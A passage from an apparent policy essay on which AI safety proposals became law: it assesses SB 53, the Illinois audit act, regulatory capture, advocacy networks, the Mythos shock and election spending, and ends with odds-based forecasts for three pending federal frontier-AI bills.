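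A worse problem is that Fisher's test treats each measure as an independent event. Three of the four measures that became law are in California's SB 53, so one governor's signature accounts for most of the adoptions. The fourth became law in Illinois, where legislators could build on what California had done. Even before correcting for this dependence, the p-values are best read as showing that thirteen measures are too few to prove much.

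Low cost and security use predict adoption less well in the table than one might expect. Legislators can change a measure's cost while drafting it. Strong information security was expensive as proposed in 2023, but SB 53 mainly requires a company to describe its security and follow that description. A measure's original cost may therefore be a better predictor of how much legislators will cut from it than of whether they will adopt it. Security use scores low partly because the list of proposals leaves out the chip export controls, the most durable national-security measure.

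### Light rules and heavy ones

CSIS compared whole texts and mainly concluded that demanding state bills failed while modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. It also found that bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions and become more alike as they move through the legislature. The results for the thirteen measures are consistent with this, since the two features with the lowest p-values are company practice and the absence of stopping power.

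The evidence for this conclusion is thin. CSIS compared six state bills, of which three had become law, two were still pending, and only SB 1047 had clearly failed. Heavy bills also did better in the legislatures than the conclusion suggests. Legislators in California and New York passed heavy rules that their governors were unwilling to sign.

The changes to individual clauses are better evidence because there are more of them. They mostly support CSIS's explanation, but they also show that a low cost to companies does not guarantee adoption. The shutdown disclosure would have cost companies almost nothing, yet legislators removed it from SB 53. CSIS also found that many of the texts do not require a company to appoint a senior person to oversee its safety framework. It suggested that lawmakers were reluctant to impose personal accountability and that companies disliked such specific rules.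 By contrast, Illinois's audit requirement passed even though it was one of the more burdensome clauses in any state bill.

Casper and colleagues distinguished light from heavy regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argued that weak evidence about AI's risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce evidence and usually cost much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to even the most burdensome process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted, such as risk assessments.

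Their paper includes a list of fifteen process rules with grades for seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The United States had only one of the fifteen, a government AI institute. Two more existed as partial proposals that Trump's revocation of Biden's order had put in doubt. By December 2026, state laws contained some version of at least seven others:

- basic information about each new model
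- internal risk assessments
- plans to reduce the risks
- descriptions of security measures
- public access to redacted documents
- whistleblower protection
- incident reporting

Casper and colleagues published the list before any of these state laws existed, so it is a fairer test than a list made afterwards. It suggests that process rules had good prospects in 2025, but it can't show that they did better than substantive rules, because it contains no substantive rules. Some of the process rules were not adopted. For example, none of the seven jurisdictions let courts judge a developer's safety documents against those of its rivals. SB 1047 would have made that comparison relevant, but it never became law.

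### Three traps

All three measures that companies already practised lacked stopping power, probably because companies have no reason to volunteer for a government veto. All three became law, compared with one of the other five measures without stopping power. This suggests that existing company practice improves a measure's chances beyond the effect of lacking stopping power. No measure in the table combines company practice with stopping power, so it is unclear whether a measure that companies already practised would still become law if it let officials block a release.

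Hindsight also affects the coding. Anyone who fills in the table in December 2026 knows which measures became law and may resolve doubtful cases to fit a neat story. Inventing a new feature after seeing the results carries a similar risk. For example, incident reporting is the only measure that became law without being company practice, and it had a good legal model, so one could propose that a measure needs either company practice or a legal model. Seven measures meet that condition, including all four that became law, and six do not, which gives a p-value of 0.05. But seven features can be paired in 21 ways, and someone who searches all 21 pairs will probably find one that fits the results.

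Whistleblower protection, which was not in the table, gives this combined rule a little independent support. California adopted it, and it had a close model in older law, though it was not company practice. A proper test would have several people who didn't know the outcomes read the 2023 texts and answer the seven questions separately, then check how often they agreed.

The third problem is that proposers may write what they expect to pass. Muehlhauser mostly avoided this. He warned that some of his ideas were more politically tractable than others, but still included licensing and remote shutdown. By contrast, CSIS notes that Anthropic published its proposal for a transparency law while legislators were discussing the main state bills, and explicitly meant it to inform them. The resulting laws resemble the proposal, but that may be because Anthropic could see what legislators were likely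 to accept. If a list were full of proposals like that, many would be adopted, and modesty would look like the cause even if the proposers had only predicted correctly what would pass.

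## Explanations that lie outside the proposal

Modest proposals may be adopted more often because they are modest, or because the companies they would regulate have already accepted them. A reader can't tell which from a proposal's text, so other explanations are based on the people and events around it. Four of these are common. Each fits much of the record, so it is more useful to compare them where their predictions differ.

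| Account | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Company consent | A measure fails if the companies it covers oppose it, even when the public is alarmed |
| People in place | Separate governments adopt the same wording, because the same people advise them |
| Timing | Governments act soon after a shock, and on the danger it revealed |
| Public and party pressure | Politicians defy the companies when voters care, and results depend on which party governs |

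### Company consent

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a good law that companies helped to write isn't capture. In early 2024 the researchers conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules or none than about the common picture of capture, in which large companies ask for heavy rules that keep small ones out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

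Experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and donations in only four. One expert worried that company announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and make their competitors do the same. This describes California's SB 53 well, which Governor Newsom signed more than a year and a half later.

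That isn't enough to make SB 53 a case of capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, which also requires that the law serve the public worse than one the legislature would otherwise have passed. Most of their experts did not think companies had captured US policy by 2024. But *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

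Critics also disagree about how the companies influence policy. Casper and colleagues compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the delaying tactics of older industries, and point out that most computer science faculty have worked for large technology companies or taken their money. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues almost the reverse, that while tobacco companies asked for more research, AI executives talk up future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can handle the technology. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it, and that by September the president of the European Commission was repeating their language about extinction.

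Most of the evidence is against the claim that talk of catastrophe is a diversion. If the claim were true, we would expect companies to accept rules about catastrophic risk and resist rules about present harms. The Illinois negotiations fit that pattern, because the sponsor gave up child-protection plans for chatbots and kept the audit of catastrophic-risk frameworks. But trade groups and investors fought SB 1047, which was entirely about catastrophic harm, and in 2026 some of the industry's richest donors spent millions against the politician who wrote New York's law on the subject. Kayser-Bril also gives no direct evidence of the executives' motives.

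The Illinois audit is harder to reconcile with the broader claim that rules pass when companies consent. *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (Bos, 2026), given to a House committee on 26 May 2026 on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, called the audit "an impossible compliance obligation". The House passed the bill unanimously the next day. The Chamber of Progress, which also opposed the bill, lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. So the industry as a whole did not consent. The claim fits this case only if it is limited to the leading developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audit. Even then, it does not easily explain SB 53, which became law with Anthropic's support and despite OpenAI's opposition.

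A company's consent isn't enough to get a proposal adopted either. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and for a stronger SB 53 in 2026, but neither request had produced a new law by December 2026. Wei and colleagues note that many firms support regulation more warmly in public than in private, so these requests may be weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

The best evidence for a company veto comes from the White House. On 21 May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order on AI testing while some of the executives invited to the ceremony were already on their way to Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played a key role in lobbying against it. The draft was already voluntary and included a disclaimer against licensing, according to Lawfare. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's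 period of early access from 90 days to 30, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models over the company's objections. The veto in May therefore seems to have belonged to people the president listened to rather than to regulated companies in general.

### People in place

The second explanation is that proposals spread because the same small group of people worked on them everywhere. Its best-known version is an October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy helped create Horizon and in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's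 first group of fellows.

Three senators were leading the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just published a licensing framework with Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank, said in April 2023 that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research that month.

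Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which licensing might protect from competitors. Horizon replied that it had no policy goals, did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk, and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that rules for frontier models would burden the big developers most. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, and Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said much the same. Both supporters and critics of the network thought it had grown because so few staff in Washington understood technology.

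Later events support the senators' offices. The network promoted licensing more openly than any other measure, and a fellow worked in the office of a senator who was drafting it, but Congress never passed it. A fellow can explain a proposal to a senator and even write the bill, but can't secure the votes to pass it. Anthropic, which critics counted among the beneficiaries, was not united behind licensing. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners".

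RAND's own claims are more specific. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week. President Biden issued his AI order on schedule. Matheny had an interest in presenting RAND as influential, but he had also worked in Biden's White House and was in a position to know.

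The account explains wording best. CSIS found that Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired a group drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for another part of the Code and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned. The California, New York and Illinois laws also share definitions and look deliberately coordinated, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

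A rival explanation for such similarities is the "Brussels effect", in which other governments copy EU rules. CSIS doubts it here because Biden's order was the first influential text, and its compute threshold became a reference point for the EU negotiators. Shared advisers explain this sequence better, because they could carry ideas in either direction.

Another test is what a government does without these people. Biden's officials had left by 2026, and the Trump administration still acted on frontier models, but it used export law and a classified cyber benchmark, which drew little on the 2023 proposals. The network seems to have influenced what governments wrote more than whether they acted.

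People have continued to move between organizations. In November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors published the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53. By then one co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead Newsom's expert group, was at Anthropic. Two other authors had joined Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, and one had gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, had moved to OpenAI.

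One of the experts interviewed in 2024 predicted something like this, saying that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Because the moves came after SB 53 passed, they can't explain its contents, but they may affect how strictly California applies it. They also make this account harder to separate from the first, because a company that hires the people who wrote a rule gains both their knowledge and their contacts.

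### Shocks and policy windows

The third account is that a proposal's fate depends mostly on when its supporters push for it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 opened a policy window, and advocates tried to use it to pass binding rules. Leicht (2024), who worked at the AI policy think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this was probably a mistake. Leicht did not dispute the risks, but argued that rules against dangers that don't exist yet impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later, if at all, which makes them unpopular and easy to attack.

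Early campaigns also reduce the field's credibility. Some officials left meetings believing that AI-assisted pathogens were imminent, then trusted the field less when evidence suggested that current models were of limited help. Each fight also leaves behind an organised opposition, and Leicht expected the coalition against SB 1047 to reassemble faster and fight better next time.

Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on institutions like the US and British AI Safety Institutes. These had met little resistance and could build expertise, and their advice would be influential when the risks became more concrete and a new opportunity to make policy arose. Leicht added that the argument would be weaker if AI improved in sudden jumps, without a serious warning first.

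Part of this held up well. President Trump revoked Biden's order seven weeks after the article appeared, but the American institute continued under a new name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026).

The prediction about binding rules was less accurate. Newsom signed SB 53 less than ten months after the article. The opposition created by SB 1047 weakened the new bill but did not stop it, and SB 1047's failure helped SB 53 by prompting Newsom's expert report. The warnings about pathogens also held up better than Leicht expected, judging by what leading companies had said about their own models by 2026.

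The next big window opened in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes a national security contact as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos". In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that future models should be proved safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Even Sacks, who dismissed most such fears, conceded that these cyber risks were "more on the real side".

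This was close to the warning Leicht had hoped for, because it made the danger concrete before a disaster. It also showed the limits of relying on institutions, since the government had a body that could test Mythos but no settled procedure for acting on the results. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) described the summer's reversals as an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority. They feared that developers would learn from it to keep quiet, because a company that reported a dangerous ability might have its product banned while a rival that hid one went unpunished. They still wanted more capacity at the institute first, but thought Congress would eventually have to legislate.

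Europe, by contrast, already had binding rules when Mythos appeared, but Just Security noted that the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. On this evidence, the date for enforcing the AI Act's duties on the largest models was, if anything, a few months too late, and the duties themselves did not come too early.

The timing account correctly predicts both the subject and the date of the federal response. Mythos was dangerous because of its hacking ability, and Trump's June order covers only cyber abilities. Biological risks got no comparable response. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think these risks need longer preparation, because defenders can patch software in weeks but can't develop and stockpile vaccines that quickly. The account explains state laws less well, since California and New York acted in late 2025 without any shock of this size.

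### Public pressure and party

Some advocates think the main obstacle to adoption was that too few people were asking for it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, estimates that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The post argues that officials rarely change their minds after one meeting, and that funders make this worse by treating a second group with the same message as a duplicate. It cites the example of screening synthetic DNA orders, a fairly cheap protection against engineered pathogens that even Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned but that the US still does not require.

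The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and says so. One of the post's figures also counts against a simple version of the argument. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. That year, the EU agreed the most demanding binding rules for large models of any place compared here. Companies did not get the outcome most of them wanted, though their advantage in meetings may have softened the text.

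CSIS reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slows innovation. But AI barely appears when pollsters ask people which issues matter most to them, according to the CeSIA post. Legislators therefore risk little by opposing a rule that voters favour, because those voters choose candidates on other issues, such as the cost of living. This may be changing, as the post counts 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

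Election spending gives a more direct test. A super PAC is an American political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI, wants light regulation and had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring more safety rules, such as Public First, had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million for the other side.

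Both sides spent heavily on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026). On 23 June, he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39.1% to 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

Spending on the two sides was nearly even, so it doesn't support the conclusion that AI money beat an AI regulator. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups with ties to Anthropic spent about $19 million supporting him. Lasher also had $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The campaign doesn't seem to have deterred other lawmakers. The Illinois House voted 110–0 for its bill while the campaign was under way,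 and members of Congress put forward three major AI proposals in the following months.

Crypto and AI groups spent $250 million on the midterms, but their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November's general election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). About 73% of their spending on those twelve races went to the losing side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that most of their victories came in races their candidates would have won anyway. The groups had anticipated some of this, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found them changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, as *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays.

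*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates what voters said, because *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the anger to data centres, and people who object to a nearby data centre don't necessarily want audits of frontier models. The results also came too late to explain the laws already passed, though politicians may have acted in anticipation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes Trump's shift in June to both the coming midterms and Mythos.

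Not every safety advocate welcomes this attention. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Leicht's warning that "Salience-fishing is a volatility-raising play". Once roused, the public may demand a badly designed ban as readily as a good testing regime.

Party matters in ways that votes don't fully show. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators shortly before ChatGPT's release and studied four AI laws. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to support mandatory risk assessments for some AI products, but 67% of the Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of the Republicans. In Idaho, a bill on the software courts use to assess defendants passed unanimously after its sponsors dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept a transparency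 requirement. A Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance split legislators along party lines.

The survey had a response rate of only about 2%, and all four bills became law, so the study can't show why bills fail. Based on the study, the researchers expected more conflict as legislators moved from transparency to stronger tools. Illinois's audit requirement is a stronger tool, yet it passed with almost no opposition, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This may be because the parties weren't already disputing catastrophic risk. The study also found that partisan fights began when a bill touched an issue the parties already disputed, such as racial bias.

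The researchers call choosing a favourable policy area "subsystem shopping". For example, the antitrust safe harbour did better when presented as a defence against Chinese theft than as a truce between rivals.

Party control predicts where laws pass. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, and no state under Republican control has enacted a comparable law. At the federal level, the reporting duty Biden imposed ended within a day of the presidency changing parties.

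### Cases on which the accounts disagree

The table lists seven decisions for which the first three accounts make different predictions. It leaves out public pressure because most of the evidence for it concerns AI in general or data centres rather than these measures.

| Measure | Leading developers | Advocates had access | Recent shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | Split | Yes | ChatGPT | Not adopted |
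| EU rules for the largest models, 2023 | Mostly against | Yes | ChatGPT | Adopted |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Split | Yes | None | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Split | Yes | None | Adopted |
| Illinois audit, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Yes | Mythos | Adopted |
| Directive on two Anthropic models, 2026 | Anthropic against | No sign of it | Mythos | Imposed, then withdrawn |
| Antitrust exemption, autumn 2026 | For | Yes | Hugging Face breach | Not adopted |

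Advocates had access in six of the seven cases, and three of those six measures failed. Access was too common to explain why results differed, and so was expert support.

Company consent does not explain adoption in general, because governments adopted both of the measures that the affected developers opposed. But the EU adopted one of them, and a federal department acting alone adopted the other. No American legislature has passed a frontier AI law against the united opposition of the leading developers, so company consent may still explain which laws pass there, though three state laws are too few to be sure.

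A shock came before three of the four adoptions, but also before two of the three failures. Shocks seem to make governments act quickly, but not necessarily on the proposals advocates have ready.

Licensing in 2023 is the hardest case for all these accounts to explain. It failed even though the policy window was open, advocates had access and OpenAI was asking for it. This suggests that favourable circumstances could not make up for the proposal's requirement of a government veto over a company's product. The antitrust exemption is different, because it would have given officials no such veto and the companies wanted it. The main obstacle was politicians' distrust of those companies, which only one of the four accounts, public and party pressure, would have predicted.

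## Judging the chances of a pending proposal

None of the measures on Muehlhauser's list that would let officials block a model or shut down its computers had become US law by December 2026. Each of the three federal bills on frontier AI pending that month would give the government such a power. The bills also contain milder duties that states have already adopted, so some provisions may become law even if the bill containing them fails.

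### The three bills

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations by size:

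- Every developer publishes a report with each new model and tells the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges at least every six months whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

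The spending test covers some of the well-funded start-ups that the revenue test in California's SB 53 misses. The definition of an incident is wider than California's. It includes any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have counted if the model was above the threshold. The audit clause very likely comes from Illinois, since it has the same ban on financial ties between company and auditor and the same permission to restrict the auditor's note-taking.

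The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan revised the bill in November. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said he wanted to make them compulsory (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

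The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could also make a company keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

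| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |
| Who tests or verifies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Power over models | Can block dangerous ones | Must approve each release | Can block those judged too dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Left standing | Left standing | Left standing |

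None of these duties would start soon. Under the July text of FRONTIER, frameworks and audits would be due a year after enactment. The verification duty would start a year after Commerce licensed the first organisation able to do the work, and Commerce would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If both became law on 1 July 2027, FRONTIER's frameworks would be due in July 2028 and SAFE's main duties would start in January 2029. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for MONITOR.

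### The price of a federal law

Congress has been more divided over whether federal law should override state laws than over any single safety duty. In 2025 it dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans later removed a similar block from the annual defence bill, although Trump had demanded it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump's order that December relies on lawsuits instead, which are slower and less certain than pre-emption.

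Both attempts at pre-emption in Congress offered supporters of state laws very little in return. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, proposed an exchange. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she agreed because of Mythos's hacking abilities. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's three-year pre-emption could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

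In return, the draft would create national duties, including safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, according to Trahan's office. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year for three years. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while IAPP's *A view from DC* put the state laws' limits at $1 million to $3 million in total.

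On paper, that was stricter than the laws in California and New York. Many advocates still opposed it. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against "a ban on state AI legislation". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His objection makes sense if a federal law tends to stay as first written, because the states have made most of the improvements so far.

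The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause over the next seven weeks, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. In it, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the resulting FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". But in September Roll Call reported that the clause still made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates.

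By December all three bills left stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Keeping those state laws pleases the advocates but may lose Republican votes. Obernolte's name is no longer on FRONTIER, though Trahan says they are still talking. But Maloy, a Republican, praised SAFE for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

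Some pre-emption will probably return if Congress gets close to passing anything, because it is the main thing the White House wants from a federal law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak, and has called for independent testing. That leaves room for a deal that combines strong federal testing with limited pre-emption.

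### A forecast in odds

A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. It is therefore useful to ask whether each bill, or a successor, will become law with most of its duties for developers intact by January 2029, when the next Congress ends.

Congress enacts one or two of every hundred bills introduced. A round figure of 2% gives starting odds of 1 to 49. Each piece of evidence multiplies these odds by a factor. All the factors below are judgements, and nobody has measured them.

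| Evidence | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from leaders and voters | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Committee progress | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sponsors from both parties | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Democratic control of Congress | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trump's veto | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Company practice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Power to stop a model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All factors multiplied | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of becoming law | 16% | 2% | 8% |

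For FRONTIER, multiplying 1 to 49 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, and

9 ÷ (9 + 49) ≈ 0.16.

The factor for attention is large because most bills get none. Trahan's work got some in September, when Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited it as an example of what the party was doing on AI. But many of the bills Congress enacts are trivial, such as those naming post offices, so a serious regulatory bill needs some of the boost from attention just to reach a 2% chance of enactment.

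Committee progress gets a factor of 1 because every bill starts again in January. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's supporters was still pushing in late August for a September committee session to amend it. Committee approval next year would deserve a higher factor, though not a huge one, because none of the eleven bills covered in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, had reached the House floor by mid-September.

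The two factors for party control cancel out. Democrats will take over Congress in January and can then schedule votes that Republican leaders avoided. But Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Governors were a similar obstacle in California and New York.

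The last two factors come from the comparison of Muehlhauser's ideas, which covered thirteen measures, too few to justify more than moderate factors. FRONTIER gets the mildest penalty because its stopping power is for emergencies, while MONITOR would require approval every time.

Company support is not a separate factor here because the signals from companies conflict. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than FRONTIER. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have the power to block risky training.

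Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, but a bill gets more attention partly because it has sponsors from both parties. Changing the attention factor from 4 to 2 would cut FRONTIER's chance to 8%, and raising it to 8 would give 27%. The ranking of the bills is more reliable than the percentages.

### Clauses that can travel

Congress is unlikely to pass more than one of these bills, so the chance that one becomes law is roughly the sum of their individual chances, about 25%. A clause can also become law if members put it into another bill that passes.

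Proposals often move from one bill to another. The Great American AI Act borrowed text from an older bipartisan bill that would put CAISI on a permanent legal footing, according to DLA Piper. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress put rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess AI into the annual defence act that month, while broader bills on children's online safety ran into disputes over pre-emption and enforcement. Testing could also come through the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

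Two guesses are enough for a rough forecast: the chance that a clause survives if one of the three bills passes (*s*), and the chance that it becomes law elsewhere if none does (*e*). Then

chance of the clause = 0.25 × *s* + 0.75 × *e*.

| Clause in federal law by January 2029 | *s* | *e* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent federal testing body | 0.90 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | 0.95 | 0.10 | 31% |
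| Outside audits | 0.70 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Emergency power to stop a model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Approval before release | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3% |

A testing body has by far the best chance because both the Biden and Trump administrations have wanted one. Requirements for frameworks and incident reports come next. The largest developers already have these duties under state law, but there are few other bills that a federal version could be added to. If a bill passes, the emergency power has only an even chance of still being in it, because it is an obvious provision to drop to get the president's signature.

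### Back-testing on licensing and audits

In September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal hoped to pass licensing rules for AI companies by the end of the year, according to The Verge Today's *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*. Licensing had plenty of attention (4), sponsors from both parties (2), a divided Congress (1) and the strongest kind of stopping power (0.25). These factors multiply to 2, which gives a 4% chance. Congress didn't pass the rules, which seems to support the method.

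But the factor of 0.25 comes partly from knowing that licensing failed. Somebody in 2023 would have had no reason to use it, and might well have doubled the odds instead because OpenAI was asking for licensing. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or a chance of 25%, which is far too optimistic in hindsight, though not absurd.

Even the 4% forecast would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether officials would control model releases, because it covered only statutes. In June 2026, the administration delayed one company's model and restricted another's without any licensing law.

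The method does worse on audits. Suppose someone had asked at the end of 2025 whether any state would require outside audits of frontier developers within a year. The congressional figure of 2% is no use for state laws, but two states had considered an audit clause and both had removed it. A standard rule for very small samples, due to Laplace, adds one success and one failure to the record:

(0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25%.

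Those are odds of 1 to 3. Halving them to account for the trade groups' opposition gives 1 to 6, or about 14%. Five months later, the Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement with almost no votes against it.

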